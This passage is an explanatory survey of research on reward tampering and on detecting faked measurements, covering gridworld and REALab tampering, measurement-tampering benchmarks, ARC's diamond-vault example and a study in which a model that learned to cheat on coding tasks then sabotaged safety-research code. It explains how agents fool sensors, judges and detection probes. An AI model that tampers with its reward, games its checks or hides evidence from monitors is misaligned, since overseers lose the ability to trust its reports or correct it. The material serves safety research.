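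*CoinRun* (2023) reports a different remedy. An agent using the ACE method trained on levels with the coin at the end, then kept learning in test levels without reward information, and generalised to the right goal. This shows that an agent may not need rewards in the new situations, as long as it has some way to recognise that its earlier rewards fit more than one goal.

These experiments all separate one feature of the game from another. Like the edits to the maze network, they do not resolve the distality problem, because the coin always appears with its pixels and always adds to the score.

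### Why agreement does not settle the goal

An input channel that always agrees with the others in training adds another candidate for the goal without ruling any out. It can help settle the goal only if it disagrees with the others in some episodes, and which candidates those episodes rule out depends on the reward.

Suppose some training episodes have a photograph in front of the camera and an empty bin, and others have a brick of the right weight in the bin.

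| What the reward requires | Reward with the photograph | Reward with the brick | Goals that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right image | 1 | 0 | The image, the reward register |
| The right weight | 0 | 1 | The weight, the reward register |
| Both | 0 | 0 | The box, both readings together, the reward register |

In the first row, the scale may help the robot notice that the bin is empty, but the robot then learns from the reward that the box doesn't matter, so the disagreement between the readings rules out the goal the designers wanted. The photograph and the brick rule out the single readings and leave the box as the goal only when the reward requires both readings.

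Sensors with independent errors produce some of these disagreements without anyone staging them. In the earlier example, the reward follows a majority vote of three sensors, each wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, any one sensor disagrees with the reward in 9% of episodes, while the true state of the box disagrees with it in only 2.8%, so the true state predicts the reward better than any single reading does. If the three sensors always err together, each reading matches the reward every time and the true state matches it only 90% of the time, so training favours the readings.

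## What redundant measurements do against reward tampering

The agents in those experiments could not interfere with their reward, so the results don't show whether a goal about the world would persist if they could. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gave agents that opportunity in a small grid world, where an agent waters tomatoes that later dry out and earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. Stepping on one square makes all the tomatoes look watered. The researchers separately counted the tomatoes that really were watered, but the agent never received this count. Both standard learning algorithms they tested earned high reward from the special square while the tomatoes dried out.

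The agent's reward depends on a separate reading for each tomato but, as with the delusion box, one action falsifies them all.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind built REALab (2020), a simulated three-dimensional world where feedback reaches the agent through objects it can push around. The same group used it to test decoupled approval, a remedy for tampering that is related to the decoupled feedback in Everitt and colleagues' theorems. Approval is a supervisor's rating of a single action. Ordinarily, the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken, but with decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and gets a rating of another, which it picks independently.

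Suppose the supervisor gives 0.8 for delivering a box and 0 for tampering, but tampering makes any rating read 1.

| What the robot does | Rating it receives for delivering | Rating it receives for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers | 0.8 | 0 |
| Tampers | 1 | 1 |
| Average, if it does each half the time | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With ordinary approval, the robot is rated 0.8 for delivering and 1 for tampering, so training favours tampering. With decoupled approval, tampering raises both ratings to 1, but delivering has the higher average rating. In REALab, agents trained on ordinary feedback learned to tamper, while agents trained with decoupled approval learned the task.

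Decoupling stops an action from producing a false rating of itself, without adding a measurement. It would fail if tampering could set ratings of tampering to 1 and ratings of delivering to 0, because the average rating would then be 0.5 for tampering and 0.4 for delivering.

### The measurement-tampering benchmarks

Another approach is to measure the outcome in several ways and look for signs that the measurements are false. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four datasets to test this. They created the examples of tampering themselves rather than training an AI system to tamper.

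| Dataset | What should be true | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A "diamond" is still in a list called a vault after a short program runs | Three: the greatest shine and hardness of anything in the vault, and the vault's printed description | Programs made only of simple actions that never fool the measurements |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story will reach its profit target | Three: what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records | Stories in very simple language |
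| Text properties | A passage meets a certain condition, which triggers three changes to the passage | Three: whether the changed passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Passages with no other instructions that imitate those changes |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Five to ten tests | Programs of at most four lines |

In the trusted examples, every measurement matches the truth. In the untrusted examples, all the measurements can be "yes" when the true answer is "no", which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. In a real positive, the measurements are "yes" and correct. A detection method can use the measurements from both sets, but not the true answers for the untrusted examples. This setup imitates a case in which engineers understand an AI system's early behaviour well enough to rule out tampering, but can't be sure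 about its behaviour after further training.

The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted examples, 8,000 are real positives, 2,000 are fake positives, 7,000 have only negative measurements, and 3,000 have a mix of positive and negative measurements.

The main methods start with a language model trained to predict the measurements from the text. To predict them well, the model may have to infer whether the diamond is still there. The researchers then try to extract that information, often with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As an upper bound for comparison, they trained other detectors on the true answers.

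The simplest baselines train a model to predict whether all the measurements will say "yes", using either the trusted examples alone or all the examples. Four methods try to improve on this:

- Probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagree.
- Dirtiness probing trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fakes look stranger than real successes.
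- Probing after concept erasure removes the part of the activations that encodes whether all the measurements say "yes", then trains a probe on the trusted examples.
- Exclusion fine-tuning trains the model to predict each measurement on every example, but leaves out untrusted positives when it trains the overall verdict.

On the diamond dataset, all four methods beat the baselines. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues say in one place that the methods came close to the ceiling and in another that they did not.

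On the generated stories, the ceiling was nearly perfect. Probing for evidence of tampering did best but scored well below the ceiling, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. A plain probe trained on the trusted stories scored below 0.5, so it tended to rank fakes above real successes. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering clearly beat the baselines but stayed below the ceiling. On function correctness, no method closed the large gap between the simplest baselines and the ceiling. The models were worse at predicting the measurements in the last two datasets, which left less information for any probe to find.

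### What failed tampering leaves behind

Of the probes, only the one that looks for evidence of tampering uses several measurements. Roger and colleagues illustrate it with two cameras watching a diamond. If an AI system hacks one camera but not the other, the two recordings contradict each other. If it honestly tries to protect the diamond and fails, both cameras would normally show that the diamond is gone.

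In the fakes that the probe has to catch, every measurement is positive, so the measurements don't contradict each other. The probe learns from tampering that partly failed, so it can catch tampering that fully succeeded only if the model represents the two similarly.

The number of partly failed attempts depends on how good the tampering is. Suppose no box is in the bin and a robot tries to fake three sensor readings.

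| Chance of faking the readings | All three fakes succeed | The sensors disagree | All three fakes fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for each sensor, independently | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 80% for each sensor, independently | 51.2% | 48% | 0.8% |
| 99% for each sensor, independently | 97% | 3% | almost never |
| 80% for a single action that fakes all three | 80% | never | 20% |

Independent sensors therefore provide plenty of evidence against a clumsy tamperer but little against a skilled one, and none if a single action controls every reading.

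Training can also remove evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues point out that an agent trained to avoid detection would have an incentive to produce data without signs of tampering, though they did not test their methods against such an agent. They suggest creating partly tampered examples by hand or training a model to tamper in a safer setting.

Disagreement between measurements is also weak evidence of tampering if it often has other causes. In the function dataset, a program with an ordinary mistake can pass three tests and fail two, so a probe trained on disagreement may learn to detect mistakes. In the text dataset, measurements can disagree by chance. Such disagreements probably explain some of the poor results, although the probe still beat the baselines on text properties.

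The probe failed in a more worrying way when Roger and colleagues added a statement to each story about whether the auditor's findings would be inconsistent and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The probe could distinguish its training examples by learning whether the auditor would notice something, but in a successful fake the auditor notices nothing. The researchers also trained entire models from scratch to detect evidence of tampering, instead of adding a probe to a model that already predicted the measurements, and some of these scored between 0.90 and 0.95.

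The added statements are unrealistic, but a capable agent that plans to fake measurements has good reason to work out whether anyone will notice. Its internal states may then contain the same distinction that misled the probe.

Detecting tampering also differs from detecting failure. The diamond scores leave out cases in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have read "yes" even if the diamond were missing. In those cases, someone has protected the diamond and made a measurement unreliable. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't distinguish a successful fake from a case in which the AI system protects the measurements from someone else's tampering.

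### Detecting fakes without comparing measurements

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports competitive results on the same benchmark without using the untrusted measurements. ACE, also used in the CoinRun experiments, trains several classifiers that fit the trusted examples but give different answers on some of the new ones. For the box robot, one classifier might learn to detect the box and another a camera image of it.

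The method looks for new examples on which the classifiers already disagree most. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that two classifiers assign to "yes", it ranks the examples by

(1 − p₁) p₂

to find those where the first classifier leans towards "no" and the second towards "yes", and does the reverse for the opposite disagreement. It then trains both classifiers to be more confident in their different answers on the top-ranked examples. If the engineers assume that the classifiers should disagree on at least 10% of 100 new episodes, it picks the top five of each kind.

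In other tests, a version of ACE that assumed at least 50% disagreement performed poorly when the true rate was lower. Successful fakes may be rare, so engineers would have to set the assumed rate cautiously. They would also need the correct labels for a few of the new cases to tell which classifier detects the box.

ACE's results suggest that disagreement between measurements helps to detect a fake but isn't necessary, because the description of what happened can contain enough information to recognise one. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* connects the benchmarks to a broader problem that OpenAI researchers had studied, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The post argues that detecting tampering is more likely to work than solving the general problem.

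### The vault and the problem of hardened measurements

The diamond dataset is based on an example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An AI system operates a vault containing a diamond, which the owners watch through a camera. The system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and leave a convincing picture in front of the camera. The owners can add sensors, but a sufficiently capable system can search for actions that fool those too.

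The report is about how to train a model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using what the AI system knows. A model could learn to answer truthfully or to predict what a person watching the sensors would believe. Both strategies give the same answers in every case people can check, so this training has the same ambiguity as the robot's reward.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that repeatedly improving the measurements could produce AI systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically. The robot that wanted both the image and the weight to indicate the box is a small example. It delivered boxes, which worked 90% of the time, only until it could fake both readings more reliably. If it has to fool n sensors and each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently, faking is better when

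sⁿ > 0.9.

| Number of sensors | Chance of fooling each sensor above which faking is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 96.5% |
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 99.6% |

Extra sensors raise the threshold, so a robot that plans accurately starts faking later. With one sensor, the engineers might discover the problem while the robot was still fairly easy to stop. With 30, they would first see a much longer record of honest deliveries, and the robot would be far better at deception by the time it began to fake.

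This assumes that the robot doesn't experiment. A robot that learned by trial and error would probably make some failed attempts at tampering, and those would leave the inconsistent readings that Roger and colleagues want to use. An accurate planner could avoid the failed attempts.

ARC takes seriously the option of making sensors so hard to fool that doing the intended task is always easier than tampering. AI systems could help design the sensors and look for weaknesses. People would only need to decide whether a given record might result from tampering, and they could reject anything suspicious. They could also watch for actions that create another agent to do the tampering.

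But ARC has two reservations. First, a predictive model may learn to count whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre as a sensor reading. An AI system that took over the data centre could then replace every reading, however many sensors there were. Second, the most capable AI systems would, in a sense, still want to tamper, and only the defenders' physical advantage would stop them. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could remove that advantage.

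ARC's main hope is to detect tampering by examining a model's computation. A real diamond and a fake one should lead the model to predict the same video for different reasons, and it may be possible to identify those reasons. ARC uses a test for prime numbers to illustrate how this could fail. The test takes a number n and a smaller number a, and checks whether dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes, while most other numbers fail for some values of a, so repeating the test with a few values catches nearly all of them.

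But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every value of a. Running the test a hundred times is no better than running it once, because every run has the same weakness. A different test shows that 561 is not prime. If it were prime and 2²⁸⁰ left a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, then 2¹⁴⁰ would have to leave either 1 or 560. 2²⁸⁰ does leave 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67.

A model could similarly learn a check that both real and faked outcomes pass, without learning anything that separates them. Researchers could then understand the model completely and still be unable to tell from it whether an outcome was real. ARC guessed there was about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. It had no clear counterexample, but considered that weak evidence for the claim because the claim is so sweeping and hard to state precisely.

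### Tests, logs and graders

Language-model agents often get their reward from tests that run their code, logs of what they did, or other models that grade the result. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents that operate desktop software by clicking and typing. A vision-language model judged each attempt from only the instruction and the final screenshot, so it had a limited view of what had happened, like the people who watched the grasping robot from one angle.

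The researchers measured the judge's error rates on a separate set of tasks and used them to adjust the reward. If f is the share of failures that the judge accepts and m is the share of successes that it misses, then

adjusted reward = (verdict − f) / (1 − f − m),

where the verdict is 1 for "done" and 0 for "not done". Suppose f is 10% and m is 20%. An accepted attempt earns about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14, so real successes earn 1 on average and failures earn 0.

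Training with the adjusted reward raised success from 8.4% to 20.3% on macOS tasks, from 33.1% to 44.2% on Windows and from 28.3% to 43.2% on Linux. On average, this was 5.1 percentage points better than training on the judge's unadjusted verdicts. So one noisy judge can provide a useful reward if engineers know how often it is wrong.

The adjustment doesn't remove the incentive to fool the judge, because a false "done" earns the same 1.29 as a true one. The averages are right only while the judge marks 10% of failures as "done", and training can raise that rate by favouring failures that look like successes, as it did when the robot opened the wrong drawer.

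Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, examined what happens with several judges. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their average score is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In tests with real reward models, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. By this formula, their errors had an average correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

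Afrin and Shihab also studied what happens when a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. The winner tends to be an answer that the judges overrate. If v is the variance of the judges' average error, the expected amount of overrating, apart from any constant bias, is at most

√(2v log K)

under their assumptions about the errors. For a single judge whose errors have a variance of 1, the limit is about 2.6 points with 32 answers. It falls to 2.2 for four judges worth 1.5 independent ones, and to 1.3 for four that are fully independent. Searching through 1,024 answers instead of 32 raises each limit by about 40%. Independence therefore helps much more than the number of judges alone, but a longer search still finds answers with larger errors.

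Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge scores an answer two points too high, their scores are the same as if the answer had deserved two more points. Detecting the error requires evidence from outside the panel.

In one experiment, up to five judges chose among 32 answers that a small language model gave to each of 120 maths problems. Using all five judges instead of one increased the share of problems with a correct choice by an average of 2.8 percentage points. It also reduced how much the judges overrated the chosen answers. But choosing by the average of all five scores gave a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. None of the more complicated ways to combine the scores clearly did better. The researchers did not train the model further, so the experiment shows how extra judges affect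 selection, not a learned goal.

Designers can also vary the kind of feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and comparisons between those descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on each kind and also combined the models.

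The two kinds of feedback based on descriptions generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts that had trained on the true reward. This is evidence that quite different forms of feedback can teach the same task. But a program generated all six kinds of feedback from the same true reward, and the agents could not tamper with it. If that reward had not matched what people wanted, all six kinds would have contained the same error.

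### Fewer fakes or a different goal

Successful tampering can fall for several reasons, and we can't tell which from the number of successes alone. Suppose a robot has 1,000 opportunities to fake a delivery in each of the following situations.

| Situation | Attempts to fake | Successful fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward depends on one camera | 400 | 360 |
| Two more sensors are added | 400 | 90 |
| The robot trains further with all three sensors | 20 | 5 |
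| After that training, one easy action fakes all three | 380 | 370 |

When engineers add the sensors, successful fakes fall by three quarters, but only because more attempts fail. After further training, the robot hardly ever tries, though the last row shows that it has only learned when faking isn't worthwhile. If attempts had stayed near 20 even with the easy action available, and the robot had understood what the action did, that would have been much better evidence that its goal had changed.

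None of the experiments with several measurements included this comparison. Roger and colleagues' datasets contain no agent that could change its goal, and Afrin and Shihab's main experiment only selects among finished answers. The REALab agents learned to avoid tampering because of how they received feedback, not because they received more of it.

Even models that cheat equally often can behave differently in other situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where such cheating earned reward. As the model learned to cheat, it began to behave badly in other situations. For example, when asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials.

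Anthropic then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of its bad behaviour elsewhere disappeared. Counting successful cheats would therefore not have shown which model was likely to sabotage other work.

Better checks could have prevented the harmful change in the first model by ensuring that cheating never earned reward. But checks that catch only some cheating have a less certain effect. If an agent cheats 100 times and the checks catch 90, training discourages those 90 and reinforces the other ten. The agent may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat in whatever way let those ten escape detection.
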